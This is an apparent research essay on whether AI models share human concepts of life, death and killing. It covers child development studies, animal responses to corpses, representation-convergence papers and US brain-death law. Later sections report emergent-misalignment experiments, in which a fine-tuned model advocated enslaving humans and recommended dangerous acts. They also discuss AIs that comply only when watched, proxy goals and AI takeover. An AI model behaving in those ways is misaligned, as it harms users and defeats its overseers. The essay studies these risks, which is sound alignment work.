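Psychologists once thought that children couldn't understand death before the age of nine or ten. They lowered this estimate when they began asking about separate parts of the concept. Speece and Brent's *Children's understanding of death* (1984) reviewed research on three of these parts. Irreversibility means that the dead don't come back to life, non-functionality means that their bodies and minds stop working, and universality means that all living things die. Most healthy children in modern industrial societies came to understand all three between the ages of five and seven.

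Later researchers usually add causality, the understanding that people die because something in the body breaks down. In *British and Pakistani children's understanding of death*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and colleagues (2014) asked 188 children aged four to seven about all of these. The children were white British pupils at secular schools in London, British Muslims in London, and Muslims in two Pakistani villages.

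| Answer | White British | British Muslim | Pakistani Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead person can't become alive again | 80% | 74% | 96% |
| The dead have no need of food, no need of air and no dreams (at least two of the three) | 74% | 88% | 86% |
| All people die | 66% | 74% | 52% |
| Only non-living things never die | 60% | 46% | 49% |
| Mentions a biological cause of death | 18% | 4% | 5% |

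Most children in every group knew that death is permanent, and four- and five-year-olds did almost as well as six- and seven-year-olds. Hardly any child in either age group could explain what makes a body stop working. The Pakistani children did best on the permanence of death, probably because their families keep animals and the children often watch them being slaughtered. About a tenth of the children in London said that the dead could return but gave a religious reason, such as the day of judgment.

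Researchers disagree about which part of the concept of death children understand first. Panagiotaki and colleagues put irreversibility among the earliest, whereas *Children's Emerging Understanding of Death*, a review by Menendez, Hernandez and Rosengren (2020), puts universality before it. Both put causality last.

The children differed most in what they thought could kill someone. Almost half of those in London mentioned violence, such as shootings and stabbings, compared with 3% of those in Pakistan. Most of the children in Pakistan mentioned illness, old age, hunger or accidents. Children can evidently agree that death is permanent while having very different ideas about what usually causes it.

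### Telling the dead from the sleeping

Young children often describe death as a kind of sleep, and a sleeping lion looks much like a dead one. Barrett and Behne (2005), in *Children's understanding of death as the cessation of agency*, tested whether children confuse sleep with death. They compared 69 children in Berlin with 53 Shuar children in the Ecuadorian Amazon, all aged three to five. The Shuar hunt and grow their own food, so their children often see people kill animals.

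Each child watched stories acted out with realistic models. In one story a tired chicken lay down and slept, and in another a cook cut a chicken's neck. Other stories showed a hunter shooting a lion or jaguar, or one of these animals killing a man in the woods. After each story, the researchers asked whether the animal or person could move, be afraid, hurt the child, notice a noise, or move if touched.

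By age four, children in both places usually said that sleepers could do these things and the dead could not. Three-year-olds tended to answer the same way, but not consistently enough to rule out chance. Barrett and Behne found no difference between the Berlin and Shuar children at any age.

The groups were small, with 12 Shuar three-year-olds and 13 four-year-olds, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of experience like the one in the Pakistani villages. They may also have underestimated the youngest children. They cite a 1996 study that began by showing children real dead animals, a fly and a stuffed squirrel. Over 80% of American and Chinese three-year-olds then understood that death is permanent and ends the body's functions.

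This is good evidence that people with very different childhoods form the same concept in core cases. It gives no information about hard cases, because no adult would dispute any of the deaths in the stories.

### How language changes "alive"

Children agree less about which things are alive. In *Naming Practices and the Acquisition of Key Biological Concepts*, Anggoro, Waxman and Medin showed pictures to children aged four, six and nine in the Chicago area and in Jakarta. The children sorted the pictures three times, by whether each thing was alive, could die and could grow. The table gives the share of pictures they included as alive and the share they included as able to die.

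| Pictures | Age | "Alive" in English | "Alive" in Indonesian | "Die" in English | "Die" in Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 91% | 98% | 71% | 78% |
| Person | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plants | 4 | 50% | 51% | 63% | 46% |
| Plants | 9 | 72% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Sun, clouds, water, rocks | 4 | 33% | 27% | 12% | 14% |
| Sun, clouds, water, rocks | 9 | 25% | 12% | 13% | 2% |

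When four-year-olds sorted items by whether they were "alive", they left out about half of the plants and included nearly 30% of the bicycles, scissors and pencils. The psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed decades earlier that young children attribute life to clouds and bicycles, which seem to move by themselves.

By the age of nine, Indonesian speakers almost always counted plants as alive, but English speakers still left out more than a quarter of them. Anggoro and colleagues think this is because of the word "animal", which sometimes includes humans in English, whereas the Indonesian word *hewan* never does. In their study, 38% of English-speaking nine-year-olds agreed that a person in a photograph could be called an animal, compared with 4% of Indonesian speakers. The researchers suggest that English-speaking children want a clear word for people and animals together, and so use "alive".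 Recorded conversations show that English-speaking parents use "alive" almost only for people and animals. The words for "animal" in Japanese and Hebrew are ambiguous in the same way, and children who speak those languages also tend to deny that plants are alive.

Yet nearly all the English-speaking nine-year-olds said that plants die. They had a category that covered people, animals and plants, but many of them hadn't attached the word "alive" to it. Language seems to have affected the label more than the concept. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it also means that what a learner calls "alive" may not match what developers mean by the word.

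This variation would have little effect on a survival goal, because the goal concerns people, and by the age of six practically every child in both countries counted a person as alive. *Language Defies Logic?* reports that Indonesian adults accept that humans are mammals and mammals are animals but deny that humans are animals. This inconsistency would matter just as little, because these adults still know who is human.

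### What happens to the mind

Religion makes a larger difference, because it affects what people believe about the dead. For *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, Astuti and Harris (2008) interviewed 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults among the Vezo, who live by fishing. Vezo children see animals die every day and regularly attend funerals. They also grow up among adults who build tombs for their ancestors, obey the ancestors' taboos and try not to anger them.

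Half of the participants heard about a man who fell ill and died, and the other half about a man whose family had built him a tomb. They then answered seven questions about the dead man's body, such as whether his heart beat, and seven about his mind, such as whether he knew his wife's name. On average, they said 6.2 of the seven bodily functions had stopped, but only 4.8 of the mental ones. Adults and children gave similar answers about the body, but adults were more likely to think the mind continued.

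The story also influenced the answers. After the story about the illness, 46% of the children and 35% of the adults said that everything had stopped, compared with 4% of the children and 17% of the adults after the story about the tomb. An earlier study of Spanish children, which Astuti and Harris set out to extend, found a similar difference between a story with a doctor and a story with a priest.

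Vezo seven-year-olds consistently said that both body and mind stop at death, so belief in a continuing mind seems to come later, from the culture around them. People hold this belief alongside the biological concept. Menendez and colleagues describe children in Mexico who know the dead can't eat but also say that dead relatives visited on the Day of the Dead and ate the food their families had left out.

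Vezo people who believe that a dead man still misses his children nonetheless call him dead and bury him. For them, then, a continuing mind is not enough to make someone alive. An AI that counted people as alive because it had stored their minds would depart from this usage. The comparison is limited, however, because an ancestor's spirit is not a brain upload, and nobody asked the Vezo about uploads.

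### Animals and their dead

An animal can respond usefully to corpses without a concept of death. Social insects such as ants remove dead nestmates in much the same way every time they detect certain chemicals. Birds and mammals respond more flexibly, but their behaviour is hard to interpret. American crows and western scrub jays react noisily to a dead bird and avoid feeding nearby for up to 72 hours. However, they behave similarly when they detect a risk from predators, according to *Behavioral responses around conspecific corpses in adult eastern gorillas (Gorilla beringei spp.)*.

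Primate mothers sometimes carry dead infants, but this doesn't show whether they understand death. A mother might carry the body because she is attached to the infant or because she doesn't realise that it is dead. Carter, Baniel and colleagues (2020), in *Baboon thanatology*, recorded responses to 12 infant deaths among wild baboons in Namibia over 13 years. Mothers generally carried the bodies, for anywhere from under an hour to ten days. Visible grief isn't a reliable sign of understanding either. Johnson, Talyigás and Carter (2025), in *Macaque mothers’ responses to the deaths of their infants*, compared 11 bereaved mothers with others. The bereaved mothers rested less for two weeks but showed no other sign of grief.

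A change in what an animal expects from a dead companion would be better evidence that it has a concept of death. *Responses to dying and dead adult companions in a free-ranging, provisioned group* describes a low-ranking male Japanese macaque that sat within two metres of a dead higher-ranking male. Observers had never recorded him so close while the other male was alive. He may have realised that he no longer had anything to fear, though this is a single case.

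Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, argue that many species can form a minimal concept of death. An animal has this concept if it can recognise, with some reliability, that another animal no longer does the things living animals of its kind do, and won't do them again. It doesn't have to know that all animals die, or that it will die itself. Most vertebrates can tell living movement from other movement and learn how other animals usually behave. Wild animals also often come across corpses, and hunger, curiosity or attachment gives them reasons to pay attention. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró therefore expect the concept to be fairly common, but they don't say which species have it.

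Sarah Brosnan and Jennifer Vonk are more doubtful. They have argued that nobody can perceive death itself, so an animal can understand death only by reasoning about things it can't observe. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró answer that a corpse is observable. They also argue that an animal can understand that death is permanent without thinking about the future, because it only has to stop expecting the dead animal to act.

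Thomason and Allen (2026), in a review of Susana Monsó's *Playing Possum*, find this answer attractive but incomplete. Dolphins sometimes support a sick companion at the surface. If it recovers, they have to start expecting normal behaviour from it again. An animal that can change its expectations in both directions may not understand that death is permanent. Thomason and Allen also mention experiments from 2025 in which mice tried to help unconscious companions. If that response is innate, recognising that another animal has stopped functioning may not require a concept.

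The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only an internal summary that supports many predictions, so it matters less whether this counts as a concept in the philosophers' sense. Opossums provide some indirect evidence that predators have such a summary. When a predator catches a Virginia opossum, the opossum goes limp, its tongue turns blue, its body cools and its glands release a fluid that smells of rot. Monsó and Danón argue in *Death in Mind* that these signs have nothing in common except that they suggest death. They think the display evolved because predators combine such signs into one judgement, which predators can apply even to an unfamiliar animal. But the display might also fool a predator with no concept of death, if it disliked rotten meat and lost interest in motionless prey.

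Playing dead works for an opossum because predators respond to the signs of death, which the opossum can show while it is alive. An AI could similarly pursue the wrong goal if it aimed for the signs of life rather than for life itself.

There is less evidence on "killed". Thomason and Allen report Monsó's view that an animal can cause a death more or less deliberately, and that only the most deliberate kind requires a concept of death. Monsó thinks some predators and some animals that attack in groups do intend to kill. Even if she is right, an intention to kill is much simpler than the human distinction between killing and letting die.

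### Would an AI learn the same way?

Everyone in these studies has an evolved brain and a body that can be hurt, so their agreement may come as much from shared ancestry as from the structure of the world. Barrett and Behne think natural selection gave children a mechanism for telling living animals from dead ones, because those who could were safer around predators and could eat dead prey without fear. If so, the agreement between children in Berlin and the Amazon shows that the distinction was useful to our ancestors, but not that a learner without the mechanism would find it. The experiment also can't rule out a simpler explanation, that children stop treating something as an agent once it no longer shows signs of being one. An AI could probably learn to do that from data.

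The evolved mechanism would also make children's judgements depend partly on the consequences of mistakes. A child who takes a live crocodile for dead may be seriously injured, while the opposite mistake usually leads only to a little unnecessary caution. Barrett and Behne therefore expect children to need strong evidence before they treat an animal as dead. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that values influence where people draw a line, but only in a limited way, because the consequences affect how much evidence a child needs rather than what "dead" means.

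An AI could mean the same thing by "dead" as people do and still need less evidence to conclude that someone has died. After an earthquake, rescuers may keep digging for days because they would rather search an empty building than abandon a survivor. An AI with only a slight preference for human survival might presume the missing dead much sooner.

Most current AI models also learn from human writing, so a model that has the concept "dead" may have copied it from people instead of discovering it. Such models therefore provide little independent evidence that the concept is natural. Copying would be good enough for developers who want the human concept, but the model's answers might then depend on context, as the Vezo's did. A stronger test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would use a system that had watched people and animals live and die but had never read what people say about life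 and death.

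## Whether AI models share these concepts and tie goals to them

Nobody has trained an AI to learn about death without human writing. The closest substitute is to compare models trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and text. If they represent the world in similar ways, the world itself may be shaping their concepts.

### Do models agree about what is similar?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to inputs it treats as similar. Researchers can't compare two networks' embeddings directly, because the numbers mean different things in each, but they can check whether both networks give similar embeddings to the same pairs of inputs.

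*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also represented images more similarly. The paper then compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models.

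Their measure takes a picture and its caption, finds the ten pictures that a vision model treats as most similar to the picture and the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to the caption, and counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. A perfect match scores 1. The best pairs of models scored only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. In a test with 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

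"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Wentworth's argument starts from the limits on what a learner can store, but it also implies that few summaries are good enough for a learner that has to predict many things.

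*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure it. A network that uses more numbers to represent each input is more likely to match another network by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favors deeper networks in the same way. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly pairing the pictures with the wrong captions and counting only the similarity beyond what these mismatched pairs produced.

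They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one common measure of similarity, which compares how two networks arrange all their inputs, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable models increasingly match in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

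This sort of agreement could be enough for clear cases of "alive". If two models group sleeping people with resting people, and corpses with skeletons, both can separate the living from the dead. A brain-dead patient on a ventilator looks like a sleeping person but has a medical record more like a dead person's, so a vision model and a language model might classify the patient differently. None of these experiments tested such cases.

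### Translating between models without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence that text models share structure. It describes vec2vec, a program trained to translate one model's embeddings into another's. The training used a million short passages for each model, with no passage in both sets.

Vec2vec maps both models' embeddings into a shared space. It was trained so that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back returned roughly the original numbers, and so that texts that were close together stayed close. A second network was trained to distinguish translations from genuine embeddings, and vec2vec learned to produce translations that this network classified as genuine. The method can work only if the two models arrange texts in similar ways.

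To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the second model's embedding closest to it belonged to the right text. There were 8,192 texts to choose from for the Wikipedia passages and the medical records, and 800 for the tweets. The table shows how often the closest embedding was the correct one for five pairs of models.

| Translation | Wikipedia passages | Tweets | Medical records |
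|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 80% | 1% |

GTE and Stella are built on the same underlying model, and their embeddings of the Wikipedia passages matched perfectly even without translation, so the other pairs are more informative. Those pairs show that text models with different designs share a great deal of structure, though the translations were much worse for medical records. Translations into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were also worse. From GTE to CLIP, the right text ranked 3,233rd on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing.

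The fault may lie with vec2vec, which was trained on encyclopedia passages and no medical records. That would still be a problem for developers who wanted to carry the concept "alive" from one model to another, because a translation that worked on everyday text could fail on hospital notes, which describe many of the patients who are hard to classify as alive or dead.

### Do models agree with people?

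Two models could agree with each other but not with people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgments from psychology experiments in the 1970s. People had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. The researchers sorted each model's embeddings of the items into clusters and scored how well these matched the human categories, from 0 for a match no better than chance to 1 for a perfect match.

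The models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec, older and simpler still, came close to modern models. So a rough version of human categories is easy to learn from text, but larger models didn't consistently learn categories closer to human ones.

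The models matched people less well on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. If "alive" follows this pattern, a model could include the right people in the category and still differ from people on which cases are marginal.

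Their test may underestimate the models, because the distance between two words is a crude measure of typicality. The researchers also needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test the leading commercial systems. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a better match for Llama 3 70B when its representations took context into account. These representations predicted people's judgements of similarity and category membership fairly well, but were less accurate about features that people learn by sight.

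People also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for a model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares how leading models and professional lexicographers decide which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. With finely divided senses, kappa was 0.600 between two lexicographers and 0.551 between a lexicographer and a model. The models came within the range of the lexicographers' own disagreement only when the researchers merged similar senses, and even then the result depended partly on how they merged them.

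*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* describes a larger gap on 44 cases about patient autonomy, including refusals of treatment and doubts about a patient's capacity to consent. The physicians on the panel largely agreed with each other (kappa 0.77), and so did three unmodified AI models (0.73). But the models' agreement with the physicians' consensus was only 0.32 for ChatGPT, 0.14 for LLaMA and 0 for Gemini. After the researchers adapted the models to match the panel, agreement with the consensus rose to between 0.73 and 0.82.

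These cases were about what a doctor should do, so they tested values more than concepts. They still show that several AIs can agree on an answer when people would answer differently. They also suggest that developers can close this gap when people agree on what to teach the AI, but people don't agree on whether an upload is alive.

### Looking for "alive" inside a model

Most research on "alive" in language models is about animacy, linguists' term for the difference between living, acting things and inanimate ones. People expect a surgeon to examine someone and would be surprised if a storm did. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, found that models respond to ordinary cases much as people do, and adjust when a short context presents an object as alive. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar preferences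 in models given tests designed for people.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the parts of four open models that produce this behaviour. They gave each model pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The first should end with a person and the second with something like a storm. The models preferred the right kind of word in both sentences for 45 to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% by chance.

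Punzo and colleagues used pairs that a model had got right to find a set of internal connections that reproduced at least 85% of the effect. The set made up under 2% of all connections in one model and 7 to 13% in the others. Cutting only the 20 most important connections removed nearly all of the effect. When they changed both the sentences and the kinds of words that could complete them, the full models still chose correctly 84 to 94% of the time. The connections they had found reached only 5 to 52% on their own, so the models were also using other parts.

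A short pointer might therefore fail to pick out "alive" inside a model, because the concept may not be in one place. A pointer to the part that handles one kind of sentence could miss the rest. But Punzo and colleagues studied the difference between a person and an inanimate cause, rather than between a living person and a corpse.

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, tested whether models represent particular people as dead. They compiled a list of 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. In one experiment, they trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a model's internal numbers, to classify a person as dead or alive. The probe was almost always right when Llama 3.1 8B had been asked about the person, and right about 85% of the time when the model had been told to play the person.

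So this model has an internal signal that researchers can read and that separates the dead from the living. But the signal was less reliable when researchers used a probe to predict whether someone was alive in a particular year, especially a year close to their death. The signal may partly reflect how long ago people lived, which is usually a good guide to whether they are dead.

Nobody seems to have compared AI models with people on borderline cases of "human", "alive" or "killed". Researchers could do this cheaply by asking many people and many models about brain-dead patients, frozen heads and uploaded minds, then checking whether the models disagree with people more than people disagree with each other.

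Researchers would have to let the models answer "unclear". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that if researchers force a model to choose in a case that has no settled answer, the model makes a value judgement for them. The answer can then look as though it followed from the definition. An AI with the goal of human survival would often have to make such a choice. For example, it would have to either keep a patient's ventilator running or switch it off.

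### The effect of learning from people

All the models in these comparisons learned from data that people produced. People took the photographs and chose subjects that interested them, mostly objects large enough to see. Satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to show what they wanted to know. More data of this kind would cover more of the world but would still reflect human interests. The models might therefore be converging on the world as people record it, and a learner with other senses or working at another scale might form different concepts.

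Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning when they build models, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. They expect systems built for a single narrow task to converge less, and they note that representations in robotics haven't converged as much as those of images and text.

Some critics accept that models share structure but doubt that this structure reveals reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues for shared meaning across different kinds of embeddings, but finds the Platonic explanation unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be accidental correlation. Agreement about nearest neighbours persisted after Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, which addresses part of this worry. Their correction can't show whether the agreement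 comes from the world or from the models' shared sources.

Learning from human data helps an AI acquire the human concept of "alive", so the objection matters more for an AI that learns in another way. A system trained only on data from chemical sensors might predict a body's metabolism very well without forming any concept of a person who has permanently lost consciousness. An AI that began with human text might also change its concepts if it later learned mostly from its own experiments or from other AIs.

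There is less evidence about concepts of action. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have largely not explored whether convergence extends to models that predict what an action will change. "Killed" depends on this kind of prediction, so Yudkowsky's doubts about concepts of action remain largely untested.

### When a concept becomes a goal

Even if an AI has the human concept of being alive, training still has to make the AI pursue it, and training only rewards behaviour in particular cases. An AI could do well in those cases by pursuing "alive" or a rough substitute that gives the same answers. Wentworth's argument that natural concepts are well separated gives some reason for hope, because it implies that a natural target leaves less room for such substitutes. If "alive" is a natural concept, the AI already has it but would have to construct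 most of the substitutes. For example, "alive, except for people born on a Tuesday" would be harder to represent and no more useful.

This argument doesn't rule out substitutes that are natural concepts themselves, such as "looks alive to the people who check". Suppose this concept and "alive" give different answers in one case out of 10,000, and training uses 10,000 randomly chosen cases. The chance that none of them distinguishes the two concepts is

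(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

More data would help only if the people labelling it judge the unusual cases correctly. If they mistake a corpse for a living person, they will reward the AI for treating it as alive, and training will favour the wrong concept.

In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith accepts that an AI can have the right concept without caring about it, but he thinks it still matters how early the AI acquires its concepts. Current models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand ideas such as honesty and harmlessness very early. He thinks this makes those ideas more likely to structure the models' motives.

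Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who care about other things. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. Developers don't face this obstacle with "alive", because a model trained on human writing already has the concept. But his argument concerns probabilities, and having a concept can't be enough to make it a goal. The same model also has the concepts of cruelty and revenge, and it can't be pursuing everything it understands.

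In the role-playing experiments by Bai and colleagues, Llama always correctly said whether the historical figures were dead when asked directly. While playing them, it declined only 18.7% of questions about events after their deaths, and it often answered even after first declining. As Marie Curie, who died in 1934, it said it didn't know who the 46th US president was, then claimed that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden. This shows that a fact can be available to a model but have little influence on what it does. It is weak evidence about the model's goals, because the prompt hadn't told it to keep to what the dead person could have known.

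### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" are more informative about how training selects a motive. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. None of the examples mentioned people's lives or the future of AI. Yet the trained model gave clearly misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on a selection of unrelated questions. It recommended dangerous things to users and argued that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

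The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant. In the first set it was apparently willing to harm its users, while in the second it was helping a teacher.

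OpenAI researchers later found internal patterns that contributed to this behaviour. The most important one was also active when the original model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model to mostly normal behaviour.

The insecure code fitted at least two kinds of assistant, one that writes flawed code and one that is generally malicious. The model often learned to be malicious in general as well as to write flawed code, probably because human writing is full of malicious characters and the model could already represent them. This supports Carlsmith's claim that ready-made human concepts can shape how a model behaves.

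This is both encouraging and worrying for a survival goal. Developers who rewarded an AI for protecting people in a few thousand situations might get an AI that behaves like a generally protective person, including toward patients in comas. They might instead get one that behaves like an employee who follows the rules only while the boss is watching. Both characters are common in human writing and would do well in training. Betley's team didn't set out to train a model to advocate enslaving people, and they discovered that it did only by asking it about things unrelated to its training task.

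The experiments are also limited evidence about goals. The misaligned model still gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, and a small amount of training could largely reverse the change. That looks more like a shift between characters than a lasting aim that an AI would protect from its developers. The experiments didn't test whether training can attach a motive to one particular concept, such as "alive", and not to similar ones.

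Yudkowsky and Wentworth both doubt that current training can reliably give an AI the goal its developers intend. Researchers could check this directly by training models to protect people in simulated situations where all the signs of life agree, then testing them where the signs conflict, for instance with a dead person whose phone still sends messages. If the models usually protected the living person and ignored the phone, that would be evidence that goals tend to attach to the concept developers intend.

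Carlsmith thinks it plausible that current models' motives are quite strange underneath, and cites records of eerie reasoning published by Apollo Research and OpenAI. But he argues that safety may not require exactly human motives. If an AI tries to bring about a particular long-term future, even small errors in its idea of that future could be disastrous once it optimises hard. An AI that just refuses certain actions can tolerate more error, as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use even though specially altered pictures can fool them.

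By this reasoning, a refusal to kill people should be easier to get right than a drive to keep them alive. But Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and reject any chance to take control, whereas the survival goal is a fallback for an AI that has already taken control. Such an AI would have ignored at least some of the refusals its developers tried to teach it. A refusal to kill might still have survived when the others failed, and it would then matter whether the AI and people classified the same acts as killing.

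## Hard cases for "human", "alive" and "killed"

People disagree about which acts count as killing, and sometimes about who counts as alive or human. The dispute over "alive" is the best documented, because American doctors and lawyers have argued about it since the 1960s and have had to write their answers into law.

### Two criteria of death

In 1968 a committee at Harvard, chaired by Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat patients as dead once their brains had permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator kept their hearts beating. The patient had to have no brain-stem reflexes, take no breaths without the machine and show no electrical activity in the brain. (The brain stem, at the base of the brain, drives breathing.)

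The committee's reasons were mainly practical. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes the committee's concern about the burden on families and the cost to hospitals. American law didn't clearly let families end a living patient's life support until a court case in 1976, but no one was required to keep treating a patient who had been declared dead. Transplant surgeons also wanted organs that hadn't gone short of oxygen, and a dead donor with a beating heart could supply them.

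In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed Bruce Tucker's heart and kidneys without his family's consent, after he had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the grounds that Tucker had died when his brain stopped working. Meanwhile, states were passing brain-death laws with different wording, and lawyers worried that the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

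To prevent this, a national body of lawyers drafted the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for states to copy. A presidential commission endorsed it in 1981, and it is now the law in 37 states. Under the act, people are dead if they have had an irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or an "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

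According to Clinton, the drafters deliberately avoided explaining how these criteria relate to each other, because any explanation would have lost them support. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number". State lawmakers could accept a few gaps because judges would deal with unusual patients later, but someone writing a goal for an AI that has taken control of the world couldn't rely on judges to fill the gaps.

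The commission also rejected a narrower and a broader idea of death. Paul Byrne, a neonatologist, argued that only the physical destruction of the whole brain could prove that its functions would never return. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought that a person who permanently loses consciousness has died, even if the body still breathes. Another philosopher, Richard Roelofs, replied that nobody doubts a frog survives the loss of its cerebrum, and he saw no reason to treat humans differently.

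### Bodies that outlasted the theory

The commission did give a biological reason for the brain criterion. It held that the brain integrates the body's organs into a single organism, and expected that without the brain, even excellent care could keep the organs working for only a few days.

That prediction was wrong. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases in which the body kept working after a diagnosis of brain death. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (Joffe, Khaira and de Caen, 2021) reports his figures.

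| Time since the diagnosis | Patients whose bodies were still working |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 161 |
| 2 weeks | 67 |
| 4 weeks | 32 |
| 2 months | 15 |
| More than 6 months | 7 |

In the longest known case, a boy's brain died of meningitis when he was four. He spent most of the next 20 years at home with a ventilator and a feeding tube. After his heart stopped, an autopsy found no recognisable brain tissue. Other brain-dead patients have healed wounds, fought off infections, gone through puberty and carried pregnancies until the baby could survive.

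Joffe and colleagues conclude that brain death isn't the death of the organism. Shewmon's best argument for this is a comparison with a conscious patient whose spinal cord has been cut high in the neck. That patient's brain has also lost almost all control of the body, yet everyone regards the patient as a living organism and not as a conscious head attached to a collection of organs.

According to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, the President's Council on Bioethics accepted in 2008 that some integration continues after brain death, but still held that brain-dead patients are dead. Its new reason was that a living organism must work to preserve itself by responding to its surroundings and getting what it needs from them. Joffe and colleagues object that brain-dead patients also do this, since they absorb food and fight germs. The council kept its conclusion after its original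 reason failed, so the conclusion probably never rested mainly on the facts about integration.

A committee began to revise the act in 2020. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) listed the act's problems, one of which was that the standard tests for brain death don't check whether the brain still releases a hormone that controls the body's water. A patient can therefore meet every test without having lost "all functions of the entire brain", as the act requires. The Uniform Law Commission's draft *Determination of Death Act* (2023) set the old wording beside an alternative, which required only permanent coma and the permanent loss of unaided breathing and brain-stem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* called the change a travesty because people in comas are alive.

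The commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, says the effort failed because the commissioners couldn't agree on how to handle the discovery that bodies can live for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Reformers had already proposed several solutions. Some of those described in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (2025) would relax the legal definition to match what doctors test, while others would give up the concept of brain death or admit that it is a legal fiction.

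The old wording remains for now. In the United States, 8,416 people became organ donors after brain death in 2025, according to a study quoted in Human Progress' *DCD Organ Donations Surge in the US*.

### Jahi McMath and Terri Schiavo

Jahi McMath was 13 when she bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, in December 2013. Her doctors declared her brain-dead, an independent specialist agreed, and the county issued a death certificate. Her family then moved her to New Jersey. As *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains, people there with a religious objection to the brain criterion can require doctors to use the circulatory one. Her heart beat for another four and a half years, during which she went through puberty. When it stopped in 2018, New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

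More facts could have settled part of this case. Shewmon studied her brain scans and her family's videos and came to believe that she sometimes responded to commands. If she did, she was no longer brain-dead, and both states should have counted her as alive. The videos did not convince other neurologists. But if those neurologists were right, California and New Jersey agreed on the facts about her and differed only in their criteria.

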